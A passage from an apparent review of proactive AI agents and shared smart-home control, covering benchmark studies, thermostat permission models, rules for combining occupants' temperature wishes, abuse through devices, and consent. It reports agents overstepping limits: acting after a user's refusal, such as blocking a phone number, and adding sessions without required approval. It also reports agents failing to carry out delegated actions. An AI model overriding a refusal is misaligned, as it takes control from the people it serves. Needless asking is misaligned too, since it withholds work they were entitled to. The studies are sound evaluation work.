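An agent can ignore a refusal only after it has asked and someone has refused, so one such failure in 64 tasks can understate the problem. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often agents stopped after a refusal. The best score they report is 83.3%, for another Qwen model. These rates probably rest on few refusals, so they are imprecise, but they measure this fault better than its share of all failures does.

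Nathani and colleagues build the protection into the software around the model. One part of their agent watches and can only read information, wait or send a proposal. The software starts a second part, which can make changes, only after the person accepts a proposal. After a refusal, the agent goes back to watching, so it could not have blocked Bob. However, the person must answer every proposal, and once they accept one, the second part can use every app in the scenario without asking again, so it could still go beyond what they accepted.

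### Proposals that arrive too early

Nathani and colleagues tested seven models four times on each of 143 scenarios. The best two, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded in about 42% of runs. Claude succeeded at least once in 60.8% of scenarios and all four times in 18.2%. If Claude had the same 42% chance of success in every scenario, those figures would be about 89% and 3%. Claude was therefore fairly dependable in some scenarios and nearly always failed in others.

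The simulated person could accept a proposal, reject it or carry on with something else. For example, an agent might propose a meeting based on an email when the person has seen only its first line. The person then ignores the proposal and opens the email. The simulated person immediately accepted 72.1% of Claude's proposals, rejected 7.8% and delayed responding to 17.8% in this way. It later accepted about 30% of the delayed proposals and rejected about 5%.

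A system that treated every ignored proposal as a refusal would sometimes learn that people did not want help they later accepted. This test records what the person does next, which can partly distinguish a badly timed proposal from a wrong guess about what the person wanted.

### A robot whose mistakes change the household

Those scenarios are short, so the agent's mistakes rarely affect what it has to do later. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) studied a simulated household robot that watches where a person moves objects and tries to move them before the person does. The test covers several weeks in three simulated households, with routines based on patterns that researchers had collected from the public.

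Earlier researchers tested such robots against a fixed record of what people did. A robot that put the cereal bowl in the wrong place lost a point, but the bowl was back in its usual position for the next prediction. Patel and Chernova instead left the robot's mistakes in place and simulated a person who reacted to the robot. Two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, scored 0.634 and 0.677 out of 1 against fixed records, but 0.216 and 0.002 in this test.

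One explanation is that a mistake puts the home in a state the robot has not seen before, which makes the next mistake more likely. In the paper's simplified model, each error raises the error rate by a fixed amount. A robot that starts with a 10% error rate and gets one percentage point worse with each error would be wrong every time after 90 errors. The model leaves out recovery through retraining, so it shows only how errors can build up.

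A language model chose the simulated person's reactions. The person could leave an object where the robot had put it, return it, or carry it to where they would need it next. The prompt also mentions dropping a planned step, but the model could not choose that. The person was supposed to return an object only if leaving it would cause harm, such as spoiled food, or if they had no foreseeable use for it.

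These instructions are reasonable, and they show why counting undone actions misses errors. In one example, the robot moves a laptop to the sofa shortly before the person needs it at the desk. The person carries it straight to the desk to save effort, so nobody undoes the robot's action even though it was wrong. In another, the robot moves a mug to the coffee maker, and the person leaves it there because they don't need it soon. Their tolerance is weak evidence of where they like to keep their mugs.

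Patel and Chernova therefore report two numbers, both as percentages of the moves the person would have made alone. The first is the number of moves the robot saves, minus the extra moves the person makes to undo its actions. The second is the number of planned moves that become harder because an object is in the wrong place. The table compares their method, GAP, with the alternatives, using the reacting person and a simpler one who follows a script.

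| Method | Reacting: net saved | Reacting: made harder | Scripted: net saved | Scripted: made harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Language model alone | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| Perfect foresight | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

If we counted only the moves made harder, STREAK would be the best practical method with the reacting person, although it created more work than the person had originally. Even GAP's benefit depends on how much effort it takes to look for a misplaced object, which nobody has measured. If looking takes more effort than about 1.5 ordinary moves (17.7 / 11.7), the robot creates more work for the reacting person than it saves.

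The language model used alone, gpt-4o-mini, did badly even with up to 14 days of observations, so its general knowledge did not make up for learning the routine poorly. It is a small, older model, and a current one might do much better. Corrections also helped with training. Discarding the actions that the scripted person had rejected reduced the net saving by 14.3 percentage points.

### Standing instructions

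People can avoid some of this guesswork by telling an agent in advance how far it may go. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) test this in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* with Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten scenarios that each last seven to ten simulated days. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in what they delegate. In a shopping scenario, one version wants to approve every purchase, while another lets the agent spend up to £160 but wants to approve any refund claim.

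The researchers ran 23 combinations of model and agent software 90 times each. They scored how often the agent went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing something privately, suggesting it or doing it. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 5, matched the user's wishes in 54.3% of tasks, and the worst in 35.5%. The quality of the work varied far more, from 14 to 67 out of 100. Letting GPT 5.6 Sol reason longer raised its work score from 50.0 to 58.9 but barely changed how well it stayed within the user's limits.

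An agent that asks when the user has told it to go ahead also produces a mismatch, though not a breach. Where users had delegated an action, agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77.2% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46.0%. On tasks without a request in KnowU-Bench, by contrast, Claude most often failed by acting when it should have stayed silent. The tasks and models differ, so these results don't conflict, but they suggest that making agents more cautious in general would fix the unwanted actions while worsening the failure to carry out delegated ones.

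Oh and colleagues gave 30 people a questionnaire with scripted records of an agent's behaviour to find out how much they minded it. In one record, a user taking a language class says, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2, the agent asks first. On day 4, it adds a suitable session and a reminder in a free slot without asking, then reports what it has done.

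Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in the simulated week. Across the records, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went against the user's wishes after respecting them, and rose by only 1.27 when it respected them again. In records where the agent respected the wishes, went against them and then respected them again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate.

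Acting without approval bothered people more than asking unnecessarily. When the user required approval, 68.3% of choices favoured an agent that asked but made a small mistake over one that did perfect work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15.0% favoured an agent that made a small mistake without asking over one that did perfect work but asked anyway. However, one participant lost trust in an agent that asked twice after the user had told it not to.

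Language models rated the agents' trustworthiness more leniently than the human participants did. They gave Claude Opus 5 about 4.6 out of 5 for competence, although it matched users' limits in only about half of tasks. A developer who relied on these ratings could miss a fault that matters a great deal to people. But the 30 participants were reading about someone else's calendar, and most had already used AI agents, so a breach in their own home might affect them differently.

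### Twenty people with smart glasses

ProAgent comes closer to ordinary life. It runs on smart glasses and a phone, follows what the wearer is doing through cameras and other sensors, and offers information such as bus times or price comparisons. Twenty volunteers with an average age of 24.3 recorded 92 hours of their days and marked when they would have wanted help. They then rated the help that ProAgent and three other systems generated from real recordings.

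Of the 20 participants, 17 (85%) were satisfied and willing to use ProAgent in daily life, and 15 (75%) found its help useful. The sample was small. Even if it had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure would run from about 64% to 95%. The participants had also helped create the data, and 90% of them had never used a proactive assistant, so novelty may have raised their ratings.

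Participants disliked help that appeared just because something relevant was in view. Some of the comparison systems responded to subway advertisements while the wearer was looking at a phone. Participants also disliked being asked whether they needed help and preferred a concrete answer, such as an arrival time. Some thought price comparisons were pointless for cheap goods or felt like advertising. Others complained that messages were too long or disappeared too soon.

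Users' dislike of vague questions suggests that an agent should ask about a specific proposal, as ThermoCoach did with its finished schedules. It does not mean that agents should act without permission, because placing an order or deleting a message has consequences even if the user ignores it, unlike showing a bus time.

ProAgent also lets people correct it in words. A wearer can say that they don't care about the buses at a certain stop, and the system saves this with the location as a preference for similar occasions. In tests, Yang and colleagues found that such feedback reduced unwanted help by 5.8%. In a heating system, the same feature would let occupants say aloud when something is an exception.

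### Simulated weeks and real months

Simulated people notice nearly everything. In the robot study, whenever an action doesn't match the plan, the language model playing the person receives a message that begins "You just noticed". The Nest owners who had stopped checking their schedules weren't alerted to mistakes in this way. A simulation can therefore show how someone might respond to a mistake they have seen, but it probably underestimates how long a mistake can last in a real home.

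Simulated people also respond more readily than real ones. The simulated person in the tests by Nathani and colleagues accepted 78.2% of Claude's proposals, while the households in the British heating study left nearly all their notifications unopened. The proposals were very different, but the simulated person also had little else to do. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reproduce fatigue, mood, multitasking or differences in how much people trust an assistant.

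These tests are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting satisfaction, and even the comparisons can depend on how the person is simulated. Nathani and colleagues found that agents kept their relative positions when a different model played the user. But in the robot study, STREAK saved more work than SLaTe-PRO with the scripted person and far less with the reacting one.

Living with an agent may also change what people do. Patel and Chernova give the example of someone who normally makes a quick breakfast but cooks an omelette when a robot saves them time. Their simulation can't test this because the simulated person's goals stay the same. KnowU-Bench resets the phone before every task, so a wrongly blocked contact never causes a missed call the next day.

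Short tests are weakest on rare faults. Suppose an agent ignores one refusal in a hundred. A test with 30 refusals would have only about a 26% chance of revealing the fault. A household that refused one proposal a week would have about a 41% chance of encountering it within a year:

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41

For a fault like this, software that blocks the action after a refusal is better protection than a good test score.

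## Disagreement among people who share a space

In the tests of AI agents, each agent served one person, whose answer settled whether it should act. But if a household thermostat suggests lowering the temperature for the evening and one occupant accepts while another refuses, the system needs a rule for whose answer counts. In most homes, the person who set up the system already decides, though nobody may have chosen that rule.

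### The person who sets up the home

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied how people in different living situations share control of smart devices, and found friction when somebody chooses and installs a device, in everyday use, when something goes wrong, and over the long term. *You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2022) summarises their results and adds that many of the tensions came from differences in power, technical skill and interest. (IoT, the internet of things, means household objects with an internet connection.) The more technical members of a household could use more functions, knew more about what the devices and the other occupants were doing, and could stop others from using the devices.

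Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the person who introduces new functions the "pilot" and the others "passengers". Using a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk and one-hour interviews, they found that this arrangement was common in homes with several users. The devices reflected the pilot's values, which made it harder for passengers to fit them into their daily lives.

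A parent surveyed by Apthorpe and colleagues described an extreme example involving her or his husband. The husband had installed smart bulbs, taped over all the light switches and told the family to use Alexa. The parent wanted to turn off the lights silently once the children had fallen asleep, and Alexa could not always understand the children. After a couple of arguments, the husband's enthusiasm prevailed, and the parent wrote, "Now I just deal with it."

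A learning thermostat could weaken the primary user's position, because it treats every turn of the dial alike, no matter who makes it. One Nest owner in the 2012 interviews, a professor in Colorado who lived with another adult and two children, prevented this by entering the schedule by hand, so that the Nest would not learn from his family's settings. He told Yang and Newman that they set the temperature unnecessarily high or low and often forgot to change it before going out. The others could presumably still turn the dial for an evening, but they no longer influenced the following week's schedule.

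He may have been right that this saved energy. But Yang and Newman interviewed only him, so there is no record of whether his family considered their own settings unnecessary. Another owner, who lived with two other people, wondered how the Nest interpreted adjustments made by several people.

### What an account allows

Software permissions can create the same imbalance. In its help page *Shared User vs. Primary Account Holder* (2026), the thermostat maker Mysa describes two levels of access. The owner, who created the home's account, can save schedules, set up functions that depend on phone location, and invite or remove other people. A shared user can change the temperature and apply a schedule that the owner has already saved. In many homes, nothing happens when a shared user presses "Save Schedule", and Mysa advises asking the owner to save it.

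Suppose the saved schedule sets 19 °C in the evening and a shared user wants 21 °C. Either person can change tonight's temperature, but only the owner can edit the schedule. The owner could change it once for the whole winter. Without the owner's help, the shared user would have to turn the heating up every evening, about 180 times in six months.

Location sensing can have a similar effect. One respondent told Apthorpe and colleagues that the household's Nest thermostat switched to energy-saving mode based on his wife's phone. If she was out and he was home, he had to cancel that mode and set the temperature himself. The couple also disagreed about the temperature at night, since she liked 70 °F (21 °C) and he found that too cold. Even if the thermostat had learned both preferences perfectly, it could still have treated the house as empty whenever she left.

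A household may choose a smart-home app without much thought about who will be able to change which settings. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 valid survey responses from people who owned at least four smart devices, and interviews with eight of them. One interviewee's partner wanted to run everything through Alexa "to keep everything easy and streamlined", while the interviewee "didn't really care about the brand". The slides for the conference talk of the same name (2026) quote a participant whose wife cannot change a routine that he adds in one of their apps. Zaidi and colleagues invited the people with the most devices to interviews first, so they probably heard more from people who manage a home's devices than from those who live with someone else's setup.

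### Seven households with adjustable permissions

More flexible permissions might solve these problems. To test this, Zeng and Roesner built an app and installed it for about a month in seven households near Seattle, with 19 participants in total (*Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, 2019). An administrator could choose who could use each device and whether they had to be nearby. Someone without permission could request it through the app, and a more privileged user could approve or refuse.

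One woman gave her husband's account the "child" level because he had caused confusion by accidentally pairing some devices several times. Another gave that level to her teenage son and her daughter, aged 18 to 24, so that they could not change permissions. Most households tried restrictions on devices in the first few days and then chose the least restrictive setting. Only a household of three roommates kept any restrictions. These stopped the roommates from controlling the lights in one another's bedrooms, which none of them ever tried to do.

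The most common reason for leaving the restrictions off was trust. People also wanted to turn off a forgotten light from anywhere, and thought this would happen more often than any misuse. The restrictions were also complicated. After two participants asked for location rules that differed from person to person, each device needed three options for every user, so a home with 14 devices and four users would have 168.

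The households therefore relied mostly on good manners to do what Zeng and Roesner had expected the software to do. But Zeng and Roesner had recruited them through Facebook ads aimed at people interested in smart homes, and describe them as generally cooperative. Most of the devices were also lights and sensors. Housemates can easily leave each other's bedroom lamps alone, but when one person changes the temperature in a shared living room, everyone there feels it.

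The Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, also made the permissions easy to bypass, because it accepted commands from anyone who spoke to it. One participant used this to let her mother-in-law, an incidental user, control the home without installing the app. A child could have used the same loophole to get around a restriction.

### How common the conflicts are

Apthorpe and colleagues interviewed 13 people and surveyed another 508 in American households with at least two members. In the survey, 23% said internet-connected products had caused disagreements at home, while 49% said the products had improved their relationships. When asked about specific conflicts, 12% reported disagreements about who should control the devices and 14% about whether to have them at all.

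These figures provide little evidence about heating, because only 13% of respondents, or about 66 people, had a smart thermostat, while three quarters had a games console and 64% had a smart television. Many of the benefits came from watching films or playing together, and some of the conflicts came from children wanting the same device at once. The survey also recorded only one person's account of each household, and the husband who taped over the light switches might have answered differently from his spouse.

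### Turning three wishes into one temperature

Even if every occupant has the same permissions, a room can have only one temperature at a time. Suppose Ada wants 19 °C, Ben wants 21 °C and Cleo wants 24 °C. The most obvious compromise is the mean:

(19 + 21 + 24) / 3 = 21.3

Averaging people's stated preferences gives them a reason to exaggerate. If Cleo claims to want 30 °C, the mean rises to 23.3 °C, which is much closer to what she really wants. Ada can respond by claiming to want 10 °C, and the thermostat is then using two false preferences.

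The median, the middle value when the wishes are in order, is 21 °C. It stays at 21 °C if Cleo claims 30, because she was already above the middle. She could move it only by claiming to want less than 21 °C, which would make the room colder and leave her worse off.

This protection depends on what economists call *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each person has one favourite temperature and likes the room less the further it moves from that favourite in either direction. Temperature preferences usually meet this condition, but not always. Someone might like a room at 17 °C for sleeping or at 23 °C for sitting up to read, and find anything in between useless for both. The protection also requires that each person count exactly once and that there be a single middle value.

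When only two people share a home, neither one's preference is the middle value. If Ada wants 19 °C and Cleo wants 24 °C, the usual solution is to set the thermostat halfway between, at 21.5 °C, but Cleo can then get exactly 24 °C by claiming she wants 29 °C. This is a serious problem, since 39% of the people surveyed by Apthorpe and colleagues lived in two-person households. The thermostat could solve it by adding a fixed default as a third value. With a default of 21 °C, the median of 19, 21 and 24 is 21, and neither person can gain by exaggerating. But someone has to choose the default, probably the primary user.

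Another approach is to make the most dissatisfied person as comfortable as possible. If everyone minds each degree equally, the best temperature is halfway between the extremes, at 21.5 °C, which leaves Ada and Cleo each 2.5 °C from what they want. Only the two most extreme claims affect the result, so Ben's makes no difference, and the rule is even easier to manipulate than the mean.

A system can also choose the temperature that the most people would accept. Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls*, simulated this rule using comfort ratings from 58 people in a test room in Singapore. The simulation repeatedly drew six of them and chose the highest temperature on which the most people agreed, because less cooling saves energy. The predicted share of comfortable occupants averaged at least 98%. All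 the participants had lived in tropical climates for at least three years, which may partly explain why they agreed so much. If Ada, Ben and Cleo each accept one degree either side of their favourite, the rule chooses 20 °C, which satisfies Ada and Ben but leaves Cleo 4 °C too cold every evening.

| Rule | With honest wishes | If Cleo claims 30 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.3 °C | 23.3 °C |
| Median | 21 °C | 21 °C |
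| Smallest worst discomfort | 21.5 °C | 24.5 °C |
| Greatest agreement | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Taking turns | 19, 21, 24 °C | 19, 21, 30 °C |

Taking turns also discourages exaggeration, because if Cleo exaggerated she would only make her own evening too hot. But people who want very different temperatures are very uncomfortable most evenings. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a person's preferred temperature, as in the cost formula for Mozer's simulated heating, taking turns causes exactly twice as much total discomfort as always using the mean. If people are instead satisfied whenever the temperature is within one degree of their preference and dissatisfied otherwise, the mean satisfies only Ben, while taking turns satisfies each person on one evening in three.

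### Counting presses instead of people

All these rules assume that the system knows who wants what. A learning thermostat usually has only a log of adjustments. Suppose it averages them, and in one month Ada sets 19 °C once, Ben sets 21 °C once and Cleo sets 24 °C eight times:

(1 × 19 + 1 × 21 + 8 × 24) / 10 = 23.2

The system has learned 23.2 °C, close to Cleo's wish, because it gives more weight to people who make more requests. Switching to the median makes this worse, since eight of the ten entries are 24 and the median is therefore 24 °C. The median limits the effect of exaggerated requests, but someone can still sway it by repeating a request.

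Cleo may have a good reason to press so often. She might be ill, or she might be at home all day while the others are at work, in which case it seems fair for her to have more influence. But she might just have the app on her phone while the others have to walk to the control on the wall. The count doesn't distinguish between these cases. It can also record one person's preference as another's, as when Diane in the British heating study adjusted the heating at Paul's request.

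Counting each person's current complaint avoids the problem of repeated presses. *Humans-in-the-Building* (Wang, Tang and Schenato, 2024) describes a simulation in which four people could press cold, comfortable or hot on a remote control. The controller looked for temperatures at which as many people felt cold as felt hot, and chose the one that used the least energy. Every complaint had equal weight. If people complain at the slightest discomfort, the method works like taking a median. The four wanted 17, 18, 19.5 and 20 °C, and the complaints balanced anywhere between 18 and 19.5 °C.

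The controller left the worst-off person less comfortable when people were more tolerant. If everyone put up with a difference of 1.5 °C from their preferred temperature before complaining, the controller settled on about 18.5 °C, and the worst-off person's discomfort was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone put up with 3 °C, nobody complained at any temperature from 17 to 20 °C. In cold weather the controller then chose 17 °C to save energy, and discomfort rose to almost 0.69 for the person who wanted 20 °C.

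Under the same rule, as with the count of presses, occupants who complain readily have more influence than those who don't like to make a fuss. Suppose three of the four still tolerate being 3 °C away from their preferred temperature, but the person who wants 20 °C presses "cold" whenever the room is below 20 °C. The complaints then balance only at 20 °C, so the least tolerant person gets exactly what they want.

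### Keeping score over time

A system can also try to make up for past disappointments. In *FAIRO*, Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki (2023) simulated three people in separate rooms that shared one heating and cooling system. Each person's preferred temperature depended on their activity, from 62 °F (17 °C) for sleeping to 77 °F (25 °C) for relaxing.

FAIRO, a learning method, sets the temperature to a weighted average of what the three occupants want. It records how often the setpoint has been close to each person's preference. At each step, it finds the person whose record differs most from the others' and raises, lowers or maintains that person's weight. It learns which adjustment to make through a form of Q-learning, the method Mozer used for his lights. Half of its reward depends on how similar the records are, and half on how comfortable people are expected to be.

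FAIRO took about six weeks of the 62.5-day simulation to stabilize. Afterwards, the setpoint was close to what each person wanted about 64% of the time. By one statistical measure, the differences in satisfaction among the three people were 94% smaller than with simple averaging and 97.5% smaller than with taking turns.

However, taking turns gave people higher satisfaction on average. The simulation's measure of satisfaction complicates this comparison, because it counted people as satisfied when the setpoint was near the temperature they wanted, whether or not the room had reached it. Each turn lasted only six minutes, too short for a house to warm up or cool down much. Zhao and colleagues also estimated thermal comfort from conditions in the rooms, and by that measure taking turns treated people slightly more equally than FAIRO did.

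A system can make people's satisfaction equal without helping anyone. If three people are satisfied 80%, 60% and 60% of the time, it can simply satisfy the first person less often. FAIRO's comfort reward discourages this but does not rule it out. The simulated people always wanted the same temperature for the same activity, and FAIRO received those wishes directly, so it did not have to deal with people exaggerating, staying silent or pressing a button for somebody else.

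### A light switch that everyone shares

Another approach is to give everyone the same control and let them work out their differences. Krioukov, Dawson-Haggerty and colleagues (2011), in *A Living Laboratory Study in Personalized Automated Lighting Controls*, tried this in large open-plan offices at the University of California, Berkeley. The lights there had been on at full brightness from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays. Earlier attempts to use motion sensors had failed because people trying to concentrate had to wave their arms to keep the lights on.

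Krioukov and colleagues replaced the schedule with a web page that worked as a shared switch for each lighting zone. Anyone could open the page by scanning a code with a phone, then set the brightness and restart a timer that turned the lights off when it ran out. Everyone viewing the page saw the current setting. The researchers deliberately left out any method for combining preferences. People in a zone sat near one another, so they could settle disagreements by talking.

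The fourth-floor occupants also helped choose the rules. At an informal meeting, they discussed how much inconvenience they would accept to save energy, and agreed on a three-hour timer during working hours and a one-hour timer the rest of the time.

Forty people used the page in the first two weeks. Over ten weeks, the open-plan area on the fourth floor used between 53% and 75% less power for lighting than in the week before the change. The seventh floor later saved 62% in its first week and 52% in its second. Nobody reported abuse in the first month and a half, although the researchers had not restricted the page to people who worked there. But users had to log in with their university accounts, so an abuser would have been easy to identify.

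Judging by these savings, the shared switch was much better than the old schedule, which had used maximum brightness 98% of the time, but the savings don't measure whether people resolved their disagreements fairly. Krioukov and colleagues say they did not intend to study human factors, and they did not count arguments or ask whether anyone put up with the wrong brightness to avoid one. Half the research groups on the fourth floor worked on energy and climate, so asking for more light there may have been awkward.

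Automation also returned within a week, when a student wrote a program that kept extending the timer while he used his laptop on that floor. He no longer had to do anything to keep the lights on, while everyone else had to press a button. The program was harmless, and the researchers encouraged such additions and later released a similar one for everyone. But it shows how a shared control can stop being equal when one user has more technical skill.

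### Compromising automatically or talking about it

The best argument for automatic compromise is that most disagreements about temperature are too small to be worth a conversation. If one person wants 20 °C and another wants 21 °C, a thermostat that chooses 20.5 °C saves them from discussing it every evening. It can also help people who dislike confrontation, if it accounts for their preferences even when they don't press anything. One respondent to a survey by Apthorpe and colleagues said that the household no longer argued about the temperature because the thermostat set it automatically, but it is unclear whether everyone liked the setting or one person had given up.

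When occupants' preferences differ more widely, a compromise temperature can keep them from finding a better solution. At 21.3 °C, Ada is too warm and Cleo is too cold, but neither can tell from the thermostat that the other is unhappy. If they talked, Ada might learn that Cleo is cold because her chair is by the window. They could move the chair, heat one room more than another, or agree to keep the living room warm for Cleo on evenings when Ada is out, but a rule that only chooses a temperature cannot find any of these solutions.

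Among the respondents whose devices had caused disagreements, discussing appropriate use was the most common remedy, ahead of changing settings or agreeing not to use certain features. Zeng and Roesner suggest designing systems that support such habits. For example, an app could ask "Are you sure?" when someone tries to control a device in another person's bedroom, or to make a remote change that would affect the people in a room. It could also encourage the person installing the system to involve the other occupants from the start.

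A sensible system would average small differences automatically and point out large ones. People can also tell the system how long an agreement should last, which the family with the pregnant visitor in the Nest study could not do.

Making a disagreement visible has a drawback, though. A display showing that Cleo has asked for more heat eight times this week could start a useful conversation or embarrass her. Hiding individual requests does little to protect a couple's privacy. If Ada knows that she asked for 19 °C and the thermostat averaged their two requests to 21.5 °C, she can work out that Cleo asked for 24 °C.

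### When one person's need is greater

Suppose Cleo wants 24 °C because she is ill and the cold makes her condition worse. The median is still 21 °C. The median doesn't depend on how far a person's wish lies from the middle, which keeps people from gaining by exaggerating but also gives a real need no extra weight. Choosing the temperature with the greatest agreement leaves her at 20 °C, and taking turns gives her one suitable evening in three, which may not help if she cannot safely be cold on the other two.

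The rule that minimises the worst discomfort can take account of her need if the system knows how much more she suffers. If each degree of cold is three times as bad for Cleo as a degree of warmth is for Ada, the two are equally uncomfortable at 22.75 °C:

3 × (24 − 22.75) = 22.75 − 19 = 3.75

But the system needs a way to determine the factor of three. If people can set it themselves, anyone can claim to suffer more, and if the system infers it from their behaviour, the most persistent person benefits again.

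Treating a medical need as a limit would be simpler than treating it as a stronger preference. The household could agree that the room must not fall below 23 °C while Cleo is ill, and then use the median for any choice above that. This requires only one decision by people who know the facts. However, the person who needs the limit may not have an account with permission to save it.

### Control and intimidation

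In some homes, one occupant uses the system to control or frighten another. Zeng and Roesner cite research on domestic abuse in which abusers harassed victims by operating devices remotely and disguised this as automatic behaviour. An administrator could also deny a victim all access to the home's controls. Zeng and Roesner did not design their app to prevent such abuse, and say it would not adequately protect victims.

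Learning systems could make the disguise more convincing. With a fixed heating timetable, a victim can check whether the heating was due to go off at midnight. A learning system changes its own settings, often in ways that puzzled even the Nest owners who had chosen it. Someone whose partner keeps turning the heating off by phone might therefore believe that the thermostat has learned to do this.

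A reliable record of who or what changed each setting would help expose this abuse. Zeng and Roesner's app sent notifications meant to provide that information, but its platform did not identify which changes came from automations, so many notifications could list the cause only as "an automation or manually". Such a record can also harm a victim by showing the abuser every time the victim changed the heating.

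Fear also corrupts the data a system learns from. Someone who is afraid to touch the thermostat produces no overrides, so a learning system would classify them as content. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, such a person would appear extremely tolerant, and the controller would choose whatever temperature suited the others or saved the most energy. FAIRO is meant to help dissatisfied people, but it can do so only if it has their true preferences. A shared switch with no automatic compromise would do no better, since it relies on people being able to disagree safely.

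Administrator accounts and restrictions are hard to make safe because the same setting that lets a parent stop a child from turning off a security camera also lets an abuser stop a partner. Transferring control can also depend on the person who already has it. Mysa says another person can take over its thermostats through a transfer of ownership or by removing and re-pairing them, but it lists adding and removing devices among the owner's powers.

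Zeng and Roesner suggest that homes could give basic control to anyone who is physically present, without an account, as an ordinary light switch does. For heating, this could mean a wall dial that no account can lock, with a minimum temperature that is safe for the most vulnerable occupant. An abuser at home could still stand in front of the dial or tape over it, but a victim left alone in a cold house could turn the heating on.

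## Consent of the people being sensed

A wall dial that no account can lock would let a guest turn the heating up or down. The thermostat would still detect the guest walking past, and might learn from how they used the dial. Someone could reasonably accept either the detection or the learning and object to the other, so a request for consent has to make clear what the person is agreeing to.

### Sensing, inference and change

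| What a person might agree to | Example for a guest | What a refusal would require |
|---|---|---|
| Being sensed | A motion sensor registers the guest in the hall | Switching off or covering the sensor |
| Having preferences inferred | The software concludes that the living room should be cooler on Tuesdays | Leaving the guest's visit out of what the system learns |
| Having the surroundings changed | The heating goes down | Keeping the present temperature |

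Sensing people, inferring what they want and changing their surroundings don't have to happen together. A burglar alarm senses movement without inferring what anyone likes. A landlord could infer from a tenant's thermostat readings that the tenant sleeps badly, and change nothing. A timer that turns the heating off at ten changes the room for everyone in it without sensing anybody.

Some products already partly separate them. Older Nest thermostats, for example, have one setting for learning a schedule and another for lowering the temperature when the house is empty.

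Inference is probably the hardest of the three to agree to knowingly, because the same readings can support conclusions that nobody had in mind when the sensor was installed. Suppose a cleaner works from nine to twelve on Tuesdays while the household is out. The thermostat registers movement first at 9:10 and last at 11:35. These times help the system decide when to warm the house. They also form a rough timesheet, suggesting that she stayed for 2 hours and 25 minutes, which is wrong if she spent the last half hour in a bathroom the sensor doesn't cover. She may be glad to have the sensor control the heating and still object to its use as a timesheet. Hutton and Henderson (2017) write that companies often draw inferences from people's data without their explicit knowledge or consent.

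People cannot fully opt out of inferences about themselves, because other people's data may be enough to make them. If a system detects movement in the hall every Tuesday while the phones of everyone in the household are across town, it has in effect identified the cleaner, even though she has no account and never linked a phone.

### One agreement on installation day

In most homes, the primary user accepts the terms once, while setting up the device. Ewa Luger and Tom Rodden argued in 2013 that one-time consent does not suit pervasive computing (computers built into everyday surroundings). They wanted consent to be a continuing process in which people can revisit what they agreed to.

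Their argument applies especially to systems that learn. A software update can turn a sensor that detected whether anyone was home into one that estimates when each person goes to bed, without new hardware or any reminder of what people accepted two years earlier.

New people also keep arriving. Malkin, Luo and colleagues surveyed 604 people in the United States for *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*. The median household had three members, and 54% of households had regular visitors who might need to use the smart devices, four on average. In a household of three with four such visitors, the devices might sense seven people, and if only the primary user accepted the terms, the other six have not agreed to them.

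Even the seventh may not have known what the terms allowed. Hutton and Henderson describe agreements with thousands of words of legal jargon that people may not read or understand.

### Asking everyone every time

Asking more often could defeat the purpose of a system that is supposed to need no attention. If ten devices each asked those seven people separately about sensing, inference and changes to the room, they would make 10 × 7 × 3 = 210 requests before any software update. If people opened these requests as often as households in the British heating study opened notifications, they would open about four. If the lights didn't work until somebody answered, people would probably press "accept" without reading. In a thesis on privacy in everyday technology, Windl notes that many users give privacy management a low priority and that overly strict measures can deter them from adopting a device.

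Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, propose making consent harder to give by legally requiring evidence that people understood what they agreed to, rather than just a notice and a click. They point out that companies already test comprehension in online ethics training, and report preliminary experiments suggesting that this is feasible for consent too. It might work well for someone installing a thermostat, who has time to learn about the device, but it would not work for a plumber who is there only to fix a leak.

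*The Consent Trap* (2020) found that participants in Australian focus groups about smartphones wanted consent repaired and thought it could be. The report recommends keeping informed consent, while accepting that its role may always be limited, and using privacy law to set baseline standards.

A limited role also seems right for ambient systems, because not all three kinds of agreement require asking. Hosts turn down the heating by hand without asking their guests, and few people object, since a guest who feels cold can say so. When the change is automatic, an override within reach gives guests much the same recourse. But guests cannot see an inference being made, and they cannot undo it after going home. It would therefore make sense for systems to leave visitors out of the learning by default, and to ask only before making new kinds of inference, such as moving from learning when a bedroom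 is in use to learning who sleeps badly in it.

But when a system should ask, it can't rely on a confident prediction of the answer instead, as shown by the agent that blocked a phone number after its user had refused.

### Guests and workers in other people's smart homes

For *I would have to evaluate their objections*, Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with 21 people and then surveyed 386 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and race. In the survey, 91% had been incidental users at least once, and 61% had been incidental users of smart lights, thermostats, plugs or locks. Of those who went into other people's homes for work, 63% had seen a smart device there. The true figures are probably higher, since people can report only the devices they noticed. One focus group member described a house with sensors all over it and had no idea what they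 were for.

Participants disliked having the device around in only 20% of their answers about particular devices and places, and lights and thermostats bothered them much less than cameras or voice assistants. But the question did not cover what the devices inferred. Someone may be relaxed about a thermostat because they think of it as a heating control, and less relaxed about a timesheet inferred from its data.

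People who had encountered a device in a given place were more comfortable with it than people who were imagining it there. They may have got used to it, or those who minded most may have stayed away. Cobb and colleagues note that people who work in other people's homes may not have that choice.

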